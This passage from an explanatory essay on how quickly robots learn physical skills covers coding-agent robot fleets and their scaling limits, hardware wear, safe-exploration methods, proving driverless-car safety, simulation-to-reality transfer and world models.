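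Xiao and colleagues report a 99% success rate across these tasks, but they count a success if the robot completes the task within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a 44% success rate on each would be enough to reach 99%, since 1 − 0.56⁸ ≈ 0.99. They are not independent, because the robot sees how the last try failed and can correct itself. Xiao and colleagues argue that such recovery is part of being skilled. That is reasonable for a pin that misses its hole, but the 99% figure is weak evidence of how the robot would do on a task in which the first mistake ends the attempt.

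Two of the three agents failed at block-pushing on the real robot, though all three had learned it quickly in simulation. Claude Code and Codex reached 95% success in simulation in about two hours, and Kimi Code took about twice as long. Newer models have since done better at the same kind of task. In *SEAR*, a program that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote after practising on the real robot succeeded in all ten test scenes, while programs by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored 60% and 40%.

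### Eight robots instead of one

Xiao and colleagues built eight identical stations, each with two arms, a computer and its own coding agent. The agents shared code and results through Git, which programmers use to combine their work, and could copy one another's successful changes. The eight stations cut the time for block-pushing from about five hours to two, and for pin insertion from more than 1.5 hours to about 40 minutes.

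With eight times as many robots, learning was about 2.5 times as fast on the first task and 2.25 times as fast on the second. Total robot time more than tripled, from 5 to 16 robot-hours on the first task and from about 1.5 to 5.3 on the second.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, describes why extra machines help less and less. Suppose that a share s of the work on one robot has to happen in sequence and that m robots can divide the rest equally. The speed-up S is then

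S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/m)

which rearranges to

s = (m/S − 1) / (m − 1)

The sequential share of the work, s, is (8/2.5 − 1)/7, or about 0.31, for block-pushing and about 0.37 for pin insertion. If about a third of the work is sequential, even an unlimited number of robots could make learning only about three times faster, and block-pushing would still take more than an hour and a half.

In *SOP* (2026), robots that folded cloth, assembled boxes and restocked shelves sent their experience to one central learner. The time to reach 80% success fell from 173.6 minutes with one robot to 126.5 with two and 71.7 with four.

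| Experiment | Robots | Time | Speed-up | Robot-hours | Implied sequential share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, block-pushing | 1 to 8 | 5 h to 2 h | 2.5 | 5 to 16 | 31% |
| Xiao and colleagues, pin insertion | 1 to 8 | 1.5 h to 40 min | 2.25 | 1.5 to 5.3 | 37% |
| *SOP* | 1 to 2 | 174 to 127 min | 1.4 | 2.9 to 4.2 | 46% |
| *SOP* | 1 to 4 | 174 to 72 min | 2.4 | 2.9 to 4.8 | 22% |

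*SOP* describes its scaling as nearly linear, but four robots gave a speed-up of 2.4, where linear scaling would give 4. The implied share of the work that more robots can't speed up changes from 46% to 22% within the same experiment, although Amdahl's law treats it as constant. The figures are too rough to establish a fixed limit, and they do not show what would happen with a hundred robots.

The calculated share, s, also overstates how much work has to happen in sequence, because Amdahl's law leaves out coordination and any time robots lose to it is counted in s. Coordination overhead was substantial for the coding agents. Robot utilisation fell in larger fleets because agents spent more of their time summarising one another's work and less running trials. Their use of language-model text grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four, then rose sharply at eight. The total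 text needed to reach a successful policy grew much faster than the learning time shrank. Better software could reduce these losses without any change in the robots.

### Fleets that pool their experience

A fleet can keep its robots much busier if a central program does the learning. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one shared policy on 16 two-armed robots for four hours. Four robots restocked groceries in different settings, and four groups of three each did one other task: making tea, making juice, mixing cocktails or packing shoes. The fleet collected about 60 robot-hours of data out of a possible 64, or about 94%. The seven grasping arms of *QT-Opt* recorded about 800 robot-hours in four months, or about 4% of the possible total if all seven were available throughout.

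Each robot sent its attempts, including failures and the moments when a person took over, to the central learner. The learner used this pool to update the policy and sent the new version to all the robots every 50 training steps, so practice on one task changed the policy that every robot used.

The shared policy's average score across the eight tasks was 0.76 after imitation alone, 0.88 after reinforcement learning on stored data, and 0.95 after the four hours of practice. Practice removed more than half of the remaining shortfall. Gains were largest on the drinks and shoe-packing tasks, where the average rose from 0.79 to 0.91. These tasks take three to five minutes each and give partial credit for completed steps. Three robots working for four hours could attempt such a task at most about 240 times, so the improvement did not require thousands of trials per task.

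A single robot would have needed about two and a half days of continuous work to collect the same data. The researchers did not compare the fleet with a single robot, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from having 16 robots. People watched the fleet, stepped in when robots got stuck and scored the long tasks, so the human work grew with the number of robots.

### Which trials can run side by side

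More robots help only if they can run trials without waiting for one another's results. Mathematicians study this limit through bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In the batched version, as *Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022) defines it, the learner commits to a round of trials and sees the results only when the round is over. *Almost Optimal Batch-Regret Tradeoff for Batch Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) treats the number of rounds as a natural measure of how much a learner has to adapt as it goes.

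For a fixed set of options, choosing trials in a few rounds is nearly as good as choosing them one at a time. The standard measure is regret, the payoff a learner loses by not always choosing the best option. *Batched Dueling Bandits*, where each trial compares two options, proves an upper limit on regret that grows with T^(1/B) for T trials in B rounds. With a million trials, this factor is 1,000,000 for one round, 1,000 for two, 100 for three and 10 for six. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) cites a result that the number of rounds needed for the best worst-case regret grows only as log log T. For a million trials, log₂ log₂ T is about 4.3.

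The conclusion also holds for some more complex problems. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) finds that, when the best option depends on the situation, working in rounds unavoidably worsens performance only if there are fewer than about log log T rounds. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) finds that letting the learner choose the size of each round during learning hardly reduces the number of rounds it needs.

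This helps a robot fleet that has to choose among known options. In the earlier example of 1,000 mug grips, only one of which works, 1,000 arms can each try a different grip and find the working one in the time a single trial takes. One arm needs 500 trials on average, so the fleet uses twice as many trials but finishes 500 times sooner.

Learning a new movement is often different, because the learner does not have the full list of options at the start. One failure may suggest a movement that nobody would have tried otherwise, and a better policy reaches situations that the old one never did. Trials of the new movement have to wait until the earlier results are in. If learning takes B such rounds, the shortest possible time, ignoring repairs, is

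T_min = B(t + r + c)

where c is the time for updating the policy between rounds. Suppose that the mug task's 600 one-minute trials split into 20 rounds of 30, with almost no time between rounds. One arm that never stood idle would need 10 hours, and 30 arms would need 20 minutes. Adding more arms would not shorten the 20 minutes unless it also reduced the number of rounds.

One ENPIRE run on pin insertion included both kinds of work. Xiao and colleagues plot more than 80 ideas that a team of agents tried during the run, many at the same time. The largest labelled gain from a new idea, 10.8 percentage points, came from adding a training term that kept the policy close to the demonstrations. An agent later gained another 0.4 points by adjusting the strength of that term, which it could not have done before the term was added.

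If engineers can reset a robot to the start of any stage of a task, different robots can practise different stages at the same time, without waiting for a policy that completes the first stage. As with the IKEA shelf, someone must first choose the stages.

### Copying a skill to other robots

Once one robot has learned a skill, compatible robots can copy it. In *SOP*, new weights reached the robots within seconds to tens of seconds. A skill that took 22 hours of practice could therefore spread to thousands of identical machines in minutes, given a fast enough network. The need for physical trials limits how soon the first robot can learn a skill but does little to slow its spread.

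Language models can also use programs that other models have learned. In *SEAR*'s hardest simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 46.9% of the time without saved programs and notes, and 60.6% with those Claude Opus 5 had written during practice. With its own, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 42.4% of the time, so the benefit depends on which programs and notes a model uses.

A copied skill may work immediately on one robot but need more practice on another of the same model if, for example, their cameras are in different positions. In simulation, programs that worked with one camera position succeeded only 9% of the time after the camera moved, because they calculated each object's position from the old viewpoint. A trained vision-language-action model still succeeded 69% of the time. The programs succeeded 90% of the time with other faults that left the camera in place, such as worn gripper pads or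 a badly calibrated arm.

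## Wear, breakage and failures that cannot be undone

Practice can damage the robot and the things around it. In the time formula, D is the resulting delay, set at 2 hours in the mug example. It covers gradual wear over thousands of movements and sudden breakage, such as a joint cracked in a fall. It does not cover harm to people or irreplaceable things, because repairs cannot undo that harm.

### How long a robot hand lasts

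Complex hands are a weak point of today's robots. In *人形机器人的寿命短板* (彭, 2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai, a development manager at the warehouse-robot company Geek+ says leading hands with few independent joints last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps. A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so such a hand would last one to two months. Hands with more joints and a sense of touch, which cost more than 100,000 yuan, last a few weeks to three months in continuous factory work, according to a hand maker's chairman quoted in *十几万元的灵巧手寿命最多几个月* (杨, 2026), an article from China's *National Business Daily*. Both companies have their own hands to promote, which gives them some reason to emphasize this weakness.

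Suppose each trial uses the hand k times, the hand lasts for L uses, and replacing it takes time w. On a single robot, wear then adds

D_wear = N k w / L

The mug task has 600 trials. Each trial takes one grasp and each reset takes another, for a total of 1,200 grasps, or 0.4% of the life of a hand that lasts 300,000 grasps. Even the 608,000 grasps in *QT-Opt* would wear out only about two such hands. Ordinary wear therefore hardly slows the learning of a skill that takes a few hundred trials.

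Some hands break much sooner. One robot company told Yicai that Inspire Robots' hands, which cost less than 10,000 yuan a pair, failed after lifting 5-kilogram loads about 50 times. Inspire called this an isolated case and said its hands had lasted up to a million cycles in tests under load. If a robot did need a new hand every 50 lifts, 600 trials would use up 12 hands, and the 11 swaps, at an hour each, would add 11 hours to the 20 hours of practice. A hand's life also depends on the load. Honda's *Multi-Fingered Hand* page lists more than 450,000 test cycles, but only 24,000 of them involved lifting 5 kilograms, so the total is a poor guide to how long the hand would last in heavy work.

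Learning can also be rougher on a hand than routine work, because an untrained policy makes movements that no engineer would choose. The director of the British company Shadow Robot told The Engineer that Google DeepMind had found existing robot hardware "not really up to the job" of machine learning. Some robots fell apart when researchers pushed them past their design limits, and others could not run for long without a restart. Shadow Robot built a hand called DEX-EE for DeepMind to withstand this. It can take a blow from a hammer, and its fingers are easy to swap. Electronic Specifier's *The most sensitive and durable robot hand yet created* reports more than 1,000 hours of testing, including random movements like those a robot makes when exploring a new task. All the *QT-Opt* arms together spent less time on grasping, about 800 robot hours.

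### How wear changes the task

Wear can also raise N, because the robot has to perform the task with a body that keeps changing. The cords that pull the fingers of many dexterous hands tend to slacken, so the same motor command closes a finger less than it did a week earlier. As rubber pads wear smooth, a mug slips at a grip force that used to hold it. Joint sensors drift out of calibration, so the arm stops a few millimetres from its target. The policy then makes mistakes it had stopped making, and some of the stored trials no longer match how the hand behaves.

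Fitting a new part changes the task again. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a replacement gripper makes a learned force limit wrong, but the broader strategy of letting go, backing away and grasping again still applies. They recommend storing each learned skill with the conditions under which it last worked, so that after a repair the robot only has to retest the skills that depended on the old part.

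The amount of retraining needed varies. The robot programs in *SEAR* usually succeeded despite simulated wear and calibration errors, but these problems probably have a greater effect on tasks with tighter tolerances, such as pushing a pin into a 4-millimetre hole.

### Falls and other sudden breakage

Let q be the chance that a trial breaks the robot, and b the time a repair takes. On one robot, N trials require N q b of repair time on average. Repairs take as long as the practice itself when q b equals the elapsed time per trial, which is two minutes for the mug arm.

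| Type of repair | Repair time | Breakage rate at which learning takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a finger cord | 3 minutes | 2 in 3 trials |
| Fitting a spare hand | 1 hour | 1 in 30 trials |
| Workshop repair | 2 days | 1 in 1,440 trials |
| Waiting for a part | 2 weeks | 1 in 10,080 trials |

The chairman's own company announced the three-minute figure for a new hand; the other times are illustrative. With these times, D depends at least as much on spare parts as on how fragile the robot is. In a large fleet, the other robots keep practising while one is in the workshop, so the loss from breakage is more in money and machines than in time.

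Walking robots can break suddenly when they fall. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes fall tests of a life-size humanoid. Without protection, one or two hard falls, such as a sideways slip, cracked its housing, damaged circuit boards and jammed or broke its motors. With soft protectors, the same type of robot fell and got up more than thirty times in a row without visible damage. Robots can also learn to reduce the impact of a fall. *SafeFall* (2025) trained a policy that takes over during a fall. Over more than 5,000 falls, it cut the peak contact force with the ground by 68.3% compared with a robot that kept trying to walk.

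Padding and safer ways of falling make it practical for a humanoid to practice skills that involve many falls. If a humanoid breaks in every second fall and each repair takes two days, 30 falls lead to a month of repairs. With protectors that hold up as well as they did in the tests, the same falls would lead to almost no lost time.

### Keeping a robot safe while it explores

Safe exploration methods let a robot try new movements without serious damage. The simplest is a hard limit. An engineer sets a range for each joint, a top speed or a maximum force, and the controller cuts off any command that goes beyond it. ENPIRE's coding agents had to work within such limits. Hard limits need no training data, and they can speed learning by removing useless movements from the search, as they did for Smith and colleagues' walking robot. But they can also rule out a movement the task requires. A low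 speed limit would have made it impossible to learn to whip a block out of a Jenga tower.

A robot can also learn which movements are safe before it starts on the task. In Robohub's *How can robots acquire skills through interactions with the physical world?* (2026), Jiaheng Hu describes a method called SLAC. A robot explores a rough simulation to learn a set of movements selected for safety, then chooses only among those movements on the real machine. A two-armed robot on wheels learned to wipe a whiteboard, clean a table and sweep rubbish into a bag, succeeding more than 80% of the time after less than an hour of real practice on each task. According to Hu, earlier methods could not solve these tasks and often risked breaking the robot.

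A more flexible method checks each movement just before the robot makes it. One filter in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) checks whether a simulated car could still reach a known safe state, such as standing still, after the proposed action. If it couldn't, the filter substitutes a fallback action. This works well for a car that can brake, but a humanoid in mid-stride can't reach a safe state as easily, because stopping its motors would make it fall.

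Where engineers cannot list the dangerous situations in advance, a robot can learn to predict them. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained one policy to do the task and another, the recovery policy, to steer the robot away from danger. A third network estimates the risk of each proposed movement, defined as

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

where

- s is the current situation and a the proposed movement;
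- c is 1 if the robot is already breaking a safety rule, for example by touching an obstacle, and 0 otherwise;
- E is the average over the situations s′ and movements a′ that may come next;
- γ is a number, usually just below 1, that gives less weight to violations further in the future.

When γ is 1, Q is the probability that the robot will break the rule at some point. The recovery policy takes over whenever Q exceeds a chosen threshold, and the task policy resumes once the risk has dropped.

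The override complicates learning because the robot makes a different movement from the one the task policy proposed. Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded the outcome as if the proposed movement had caused it, so the task policy learned that its risky proposals did not get it closer to the goal. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed the task. Rescues by people can cause a similar confusion. If a person saves a slipping grasp and finishes the lift, a simple training method credits the success to the grasp that slipped. Luo and colleagues describe a system, TORL-VLA, that prevents this by not crediting a success after a rescue to the movements before it.

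Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by their ratio of successes to safety violations. In simulation, their own method did 2 to 20 times better than the next best. It did 3 times better on a real surgical robot, which had to bring the tip of its tool to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles.

The risk network needs examples of violations before it can predict them. For most tasks, including the surgical one, the researchers produced these examples by deliberately steering towards the nearest obstacle. A simulated block-pulling task needed about 1,000 recorded steps, and performance dropped sharply with fewer.

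*SafeExplorer* (2026) counts falls during the recovery controller's own training as well as those during the main training. For Go1, a four-legged robot, the total was still 2.8 times lower than with a standard learning algorithm that had no recovery controller. If 40 training runs share the same controller, the reduction grows to 18 times. A developer could therefore train the controller once, in simulation or on a padded rig, where most of the falls would happen, and then supply it with every robot.

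In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) had a coding agent write the safety filter for their system, GLIDE. The agent reads a description of the task, lists what is likely to go wrong and writes a program that alters risky commands. When two arms carry a plate of cherry-sized tomatoes, for example, the program keeps both grippers at nearly the same height. After every ten attempts, the agent studies the recordings and revises the program. GLIDE filters commands from a person steering the robot or from a trained policy. The paper does not use it for reinforcement learning, but a similar filter could protect a robot while it practises.

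People steering the robot without a filter succeeded in 0 to 10% of their attempts to carry the tomatoes, stand a marker on end or pour wine. With the final filters, they succeeded in 70 to 90%. Earlier filters were weaker, and the first two versions for pouring wine produced no successes. Even the final filters rely on the positions of the robot's joints and grippers, so they cannot detect a glass that has started to slip.

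### When caution slows learning, and when it speeds it up

Safeguards can make each trial longer. GLIDE's first filter for the marker task slowed the arm so far below the operator's speed that the agent had to loosen the filter. Safeguards can also block useful movements. One wine-pouring policy succeeded in five of ten attempts without the filter and four of ten with it, although a difference of one attempt could easily be chance. A policy that was also trained on failed attempts did better on all three tasks with the filter.

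Caution about software updates can also hinder learning. Luo and colleagues discuss a synthetic pushing task in which a strict statistical test rejected every proposed update to the policy, and a looser test accepted 31.6% of them. In separate runs, learning went best with no test. Mistakes damaged nothing in that setting, so caution hindered learning without any benefit.

A real robot that breaks also loses practice time while it is being repaired. Suppose that each of the mug arm's 600 trials has a 1% chance of breaking it, and that a repair takes two days. The trials take 20 hours, but six expected breakages add 288 hours, for a total of 308. Now suppose that a safeguard cuts the chance of breakage to 0.1% but raises the number of trials needed by half, to 900. The trials then take 30 hours and expected repairs add about 43, for a total of 73. The arm needs more trials with the safeguard,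 but it learns the task in about a quarter of the time.

The difference is greater if nobody will repair the arm. It would then have a 0.24% chance of completing 600 trials without the safeguard, and a 41% chance of completing 900 with it.

Experiments also suggest that a good safeguard does not have to slow learning. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, added a recovery policy to a four-legged robot that was learning several gaits and how to balance on two legs. In simulation, the robot fell 48.6% less often than with the comparison methods, and its scores were similar or better. The real robot fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes. In the block-pulling task of Thananjeyan and colleagues, the best version of their method had the most successes and the fewest violations. Toppling a block ended the attempt, so a robot that avoided it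 had more chances to finish the task.

Safeguards are therefore a weak reason to expect slow learning. They slow learning the most when they are badly tuned or when breakage is cheap. A system designed without regard for damage could leave them out, but it would still have to replace whatever it broke.

### Damage that no repair undoes

Engineers can restore a policy's old weights, but they can't undo the damage when a robot crushes an heirloom or injures someone's hand. Luo and colleagues conclude that before a robot tries out an update, there must be limits on its trials and a way to stop a trial in progress.

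They also describe how such failures can build on one another. A robot crushes an object while exploring. Its reset routine, changed by an earlier update, pushes the object out of reach. A success check then misses the damage and records the attempt as a good example, so the robot learns to crush objects.

In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel proposed a formal way to limit this risk, which requires that the robot can return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability. Under this rule, the robot may slide a mug across a table, because it can slide the mug back, but it may not push the mug off the edge. The rule depends on the robot's predictions, which are least reliable for the unfamiliar movements it most needs to try.

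The risk of injuring someone limits learning because owners and regulators may stop or restrict a robot's practice. If they stop it after an injury, practice can't resume until they allow it, and the halt may affect every robot that runs the same policy. Fear of an injury may also keep a robot from practising near people at all, so that it has to learn from simulation, dummies or less dangerous versions of the task.

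### Learning to drive and proving that driving is safe

Driving is the best-documented physical skill in which a machine's mistakes can kill. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The US death rate they used was 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a fleet's true rate λ were that high, and each death came from a separate crash, its chance of covering n miles without a fatal crash would be e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, this chance must be no more than 5%, which gives

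n = ln 20 / λ = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years to drive the required 274 million or so miles. A single fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Other comparisons take far more driving, in some cases hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before selling them.

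Fleets have since become much larger. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) gives Waymo's total at the end of March as 220 million. At about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would drive 275 million miles in less than a year and a half.

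Waymo has therefore almost certainly passed the mileage in the RAND calculation. This doesn't prove that its cars match the human death rate, because the calculation assumes no fatal crashes and Waymo's announcement doesn't say how many there were. Another reason is that the national death rate includes country roads and motorways, while Waymo's figures come from five metropolitan areas.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. It estimates that its cars avoided 841 injury crashes, which implies about 1,026 for human drivers and 185 for its own cars. The implied human rate is roughly 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, the RAND formula would require fewer than 800,000 miles without an injury crash, about 1/350 of the distance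 required for deaths.

Waymo produced these figures itself, but outside researchers have also found a low crash rate. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. It could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo's mileage was available.

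One objection to the RAND calculation is that it considers only miles driven. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher argues that nobody would build a self-driving car without extensive precautions, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. Counting that confidence can reduce the mileage needed, but the result depends heavily on how high it is, and strong claims remain hard to prove.

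The RAND figure measures how much driving it takes to show that a rare failure is rare, though it is sometimes taken as a measure of how slowly machines learn from the real world. A car that drove perfectly from its first day would still need 275 million miles to demonstrate it this way. Similarly, showing with 95% confidence that a robot arm's policy fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, even if the robot learned the task in a hundred.

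Rare events slow learning when the skill is handling them. A self-driving car that has never encountered a child running out between parked vehicles has had no direct practice at responding to one, however many miles it has driven. Near misses, staged tests and simulation can provide some of that practice without a real accident.

Continued learning makes safety even harder to prove, because each update makes earlier test results less reliable. A fleet that updates its policy every day could improve all year without ever completing a long test of a single version. Its owners would then have to rely on tests of the update process, or assume that small policy changes have only small effects on safety.

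## Practising in simulation and in learned models

A robot can avoid resets, wear and breakage by practising in a simulator, a program that calculates how the robot and the objects around it would move. A simulator can also run thousands of attempts faster than real time. The more closely it matches the real machine, the more physical practice it can replace, but the closeness of the match varies a great deal between skills.

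### From simulated copies to a real robot

For a walking robot, the usual procedure has five steps.

1. Engineers enter the robot's shape, weight, joints and motors into the simulator, along with the ground it will walk on.
2. A graphics processor runs thousands of copies of the robot at once. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 4,096.
3. The program gives each copy slightly different physical properties, a method known as domain randomisation. *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025) varies the friction of the ground, the bounciness of collisions, the robot's mass and how it is distributed, and the strength and delay of the motors.
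4. Every copy runs the same policy, and reinforcement learning updates it from their pooled results. A copy that falls over starts again at once.
5. Engineers load the finished policy onto the real robot. If it works there without further training, researchers call the transfer zero-shot.

Domain randomisation helps because engineers never know the real values exactly. If the friction coefficient ranges from 0.3 to 1.2 across the copies, the policy has to find a gait that works on all of them, and the real floor probably lies somewhere in that range. But the policy also has more to learn. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that heavy randomisation had pushed training times for humanoids back up to several hours. Their method takes 15 minutes on one graphics card, and the resulting policy copes with rough ground and regular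 shoves.

A simulator can also start an attempt from any position, including mid-sprint, where no physical reset could place a robot. In *Push the Limit* (2026), a full-size humanoid learned to sprint and take sharp corners. A fifth of its simulated attempts began partway through a recorded movement, so the policy practised at high speed from the outset.

Figure trained the walking controller for its Figure 02 humanoid on years of simulated experience in a few hours (*Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The controller then worked on the real robot with no further tuning, and ten robots ran the same network. Figure gives no exact totals, but if it simulated three years in three hours, the simulation ran 8,760 times faster than real time. Running 4,096 copies in parallel, each at a little over twice normal speed, would achieve that rate. Ten real robots with a utilisation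 of 0.5 would need 219 days to collect the same experience, even if no falls broke them.

The comparison overstates how much real practice simulation saves, because developers have little reason to limit the number of trials when simulated ones are easy to run. The four-legged robot in *DayDreamer* learned to stand up and walk in about an hour of real practice. For a humanoid, the greater benefit of simulation may be that early falls damage nothing.

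A zero-shot transfer can also depend on earlier physical tests. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), gives a general recipe for transfer that ends with testing the policy on the real robot, adjusting the simulator and retraining. Seo and colleagues describe the same cycle, which engineers repeat until the policy is reliable. So a policy that works on the robot straight away may do so because engineers had already corrected the simulator several times.

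### OpenAI's robot hand

The best-known early success was a robot hand at OpenAI, which learned in 2018 to turn a block to a chosen orientation. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how, a year later, it solved a Rubik's cube with a policy trained only in simulation. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy controlled the fingers.

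The researchers automated domain randomisation with a program that widened the range of physical properties whenever the policy had mastered the current range. The policy also had a memory of the attempt so far, and showed signs of using it to adjust to the particular hand it was controlling, with no change to its weights.

Even this project needed a good deal of work on the real hand. Akkaya and colleagues sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands and adjusted the simulator until the joint positions matched as closely as possible, which significantly improved the policy's performance. They also upgraded the parts that keep the finger tendons tight, which made the tendons last roughly five to ten times longer.

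Simulators of that period ran slowly on ordinary processors, which limited training. Simulators that run thousands of copies of a simulation on one graphics processor have since replaced them. For handling objects, many groups, including those behind the hundred-trial results described earlier, have also turned to pretrained policies that practise on the real robot.

### Why the simulation gap differs between skills

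The simulation gap is the difference between how a simulator behaves and how the real machine and objects behave. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish it from the performance gap, which is how much better or worse a policy does in reality than in simulation. A simulator can be wrong in many ways without making a policy fail.

Walking tolerates small errors in simulation. A walking robot consists mostly of rigid parts of known mass, and it touches the world mainly through its feet. If a foot lands a centimetre from where it would in the simulator, the policy can correct with the next step. Figure's robots also adjust the force at their joints about a thousand times a second, which makes up for errors in the simulated motors. A flying drone touches nothing, so the main unknowns are its motors and the airflow. Engineers can train a network on real flight data to correct the simulated airflow.

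Contact is much harder to simulate. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and two touching surfaces can switch between sticking, slipping and separating. Simulators use simpler models, such as contact at single points, to keep the calculation fast. An error of half a millimetre can make a pin jam on the rim of its hole, though it hardly matters when a robot's foot meets the floor.

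Cloth adds another problem, because many simulators treat objects as rigid. Domain randomisation can vary only the properties a simulator includes, so varying the friction of a rigid towel will not teach a robot how a real towel folds.

*RLinf-VLA* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows that a large gain in simulation can be a poor guide to performance on a real robot. Practice in simulation raised one vision-language-action model's success rate on 25 simulated pick-and-place tasks from 54% to 96%. In a separate test on a real arm, a model trained to close a drawer succeeded in eight of ten trials both with and without simulated practice, although it moved more directly with the practice. Ten trials are too few to rule out a moderate improvement, and closing a drawer is an easy task. But the result is consistent with the coding agents' failures at block-pushing on the real robot.

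Engineers can narrow the gap between simulation and reality by measuring the real robot and objects, or by training a network to correct the simulator's predictions. Coding agents can now do some of this work. All of these methods need data from the physical world.

### How model errors grow with the length of a task

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a policy's score in a simulator can be from its score in reality. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give this version for a task with a fixed number of steps:

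|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R H + ε_T H(H − 1)/4

where

- V is the policy's expected total score in reality and V̂ its expected total score in the simulator, with between 0 and 1 point available at each step;
- H is the number of steps in the task, also known as the planning horizon;
- ε_R is the largest error in the simulator's score for a single step;
- ε_T is the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for what happens next, added up over all possible outcomes.

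Suppose a simulator scores every step correctly, so ε_R is 0, but puts 1% of the probability on the wrong outcome at each step. One outcome then gets 1% too little probability and another gets 1% too much, so ε_T is 0.02.

The standard lemma overstates the error for long tasks because it keeps adding new errors even after the simulation has diverged from reality. Lobel and Parr prove the tightest possible limit, H − (1 − ε_R)(2/ε_T)(1 − (1 − ε_T/2)^H). The table gives both limits as a percentage of the maximum score, along with the minimum overlap between the simulated and real probabilities at the end of the task.

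| Steps | Minimum overlap at the end | Largest error, standard lemma | Largest error, tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| 50 | 61% | 24.5% | 21.0% |
| 100 | 37% | 49.5% | 36.6% |
| 200 | 13% | 99.5% | 56.7% |

A robot that receives ten commands a second takes 100 steps in ten seconds, so a simulator that is 99% accurate at each step can still be badly wrong about a ten-second task.

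For a policy trained in the simulator, the possible loss is twice as large, because the simulated score may be too high for that policy and too low for the best real policy. With the tighter limit, the best policy in the simulator could score up to 73 points below the best real policy on a 100-step task with a maximum of 100 points. On a ten-step task, the loss is at most 0.9 points out of 10. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says some methods practise in a learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time because the loss grows with the number of steps.

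These limits describe the worst case, and Lobel and Parr use an example of two worlds to show that it can occur. In one, the robot earns full points forever. In the other, each time step carries a small chance of moving it to a state that earns nothing and has no way out. Dropping a mug is similar, because it can end the attempt. A walking robot, however, can recover from most small errors within a footstep or two. At 50 commands a second, ten minutes of walking takes 30,000 time steps. The lemma would allow almost total failure over that many, yet policies trained in simulation walk well on real robots. The length of a task therefore matters most when its mistakes are permanent.

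Accumulating errors may also get too much of the blame. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that almost all methods that learn from single steps accumulate errors at least in proportion to the length of the task, but suggests that in practice the trouble often lies in the error at a single step. Developers usually train a model to keep the distance between the predicted and actual outcomes small, while the lemma requires the probabilities to match. If a model predicts with certainty that a mug will stop one millimetre from where it really stops, the distance is tiny, but the predicted and actual distributions have no outcome in common, so ε_T takes its maximum value of 2 whether or not the millimetre matters for the task.

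### World models as a second place to practise

A robot can also practise in a world model, as the robots in *DayDreamer* did. The model learns from recordings, so nobody has to write equations for how a towel moves. Many recent world models generate video. They take the current camera images and a planned movement and produce the images that should follow. A policy can practise by responding to these images as if they came from real cameras.

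A world model is reliable only for the kinds of events in its training data. Most robot recordings show people succeeding at a task, so a model trained on them tends to predict success even when the robot misses. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) call this "hallucinated success" and found that it was the most common error of such models.

One research team collected training data for a world model by letting a robot play. One model proposed small tasks based on a view of the table, such as moving a block onto a cube, and a vision-language-action model attempted them. The robot could run for up to eight hours without supervision, and it produced many slips, collisions and missed grasps. A world model trained on six hours of this play predicted these failures better than one trained on six hours of human demonstrations, and its predictions continued to improve as the play data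 increased to 30 hours.

Yin and colleagues then took policies trained on five to ten demonstrations and let them practise entirely inside the world model. The policies' success rates on the real robot rose by up to 65%. The 30 hours of play used to train the world model would have been enough time for 1,800 one-minute trials, and the training took another two days on eight processors. For a single task, practising on the robot would usually be quicker. The preparation is worthwhile if the same model serves many tasks, and the play needs little human labour.

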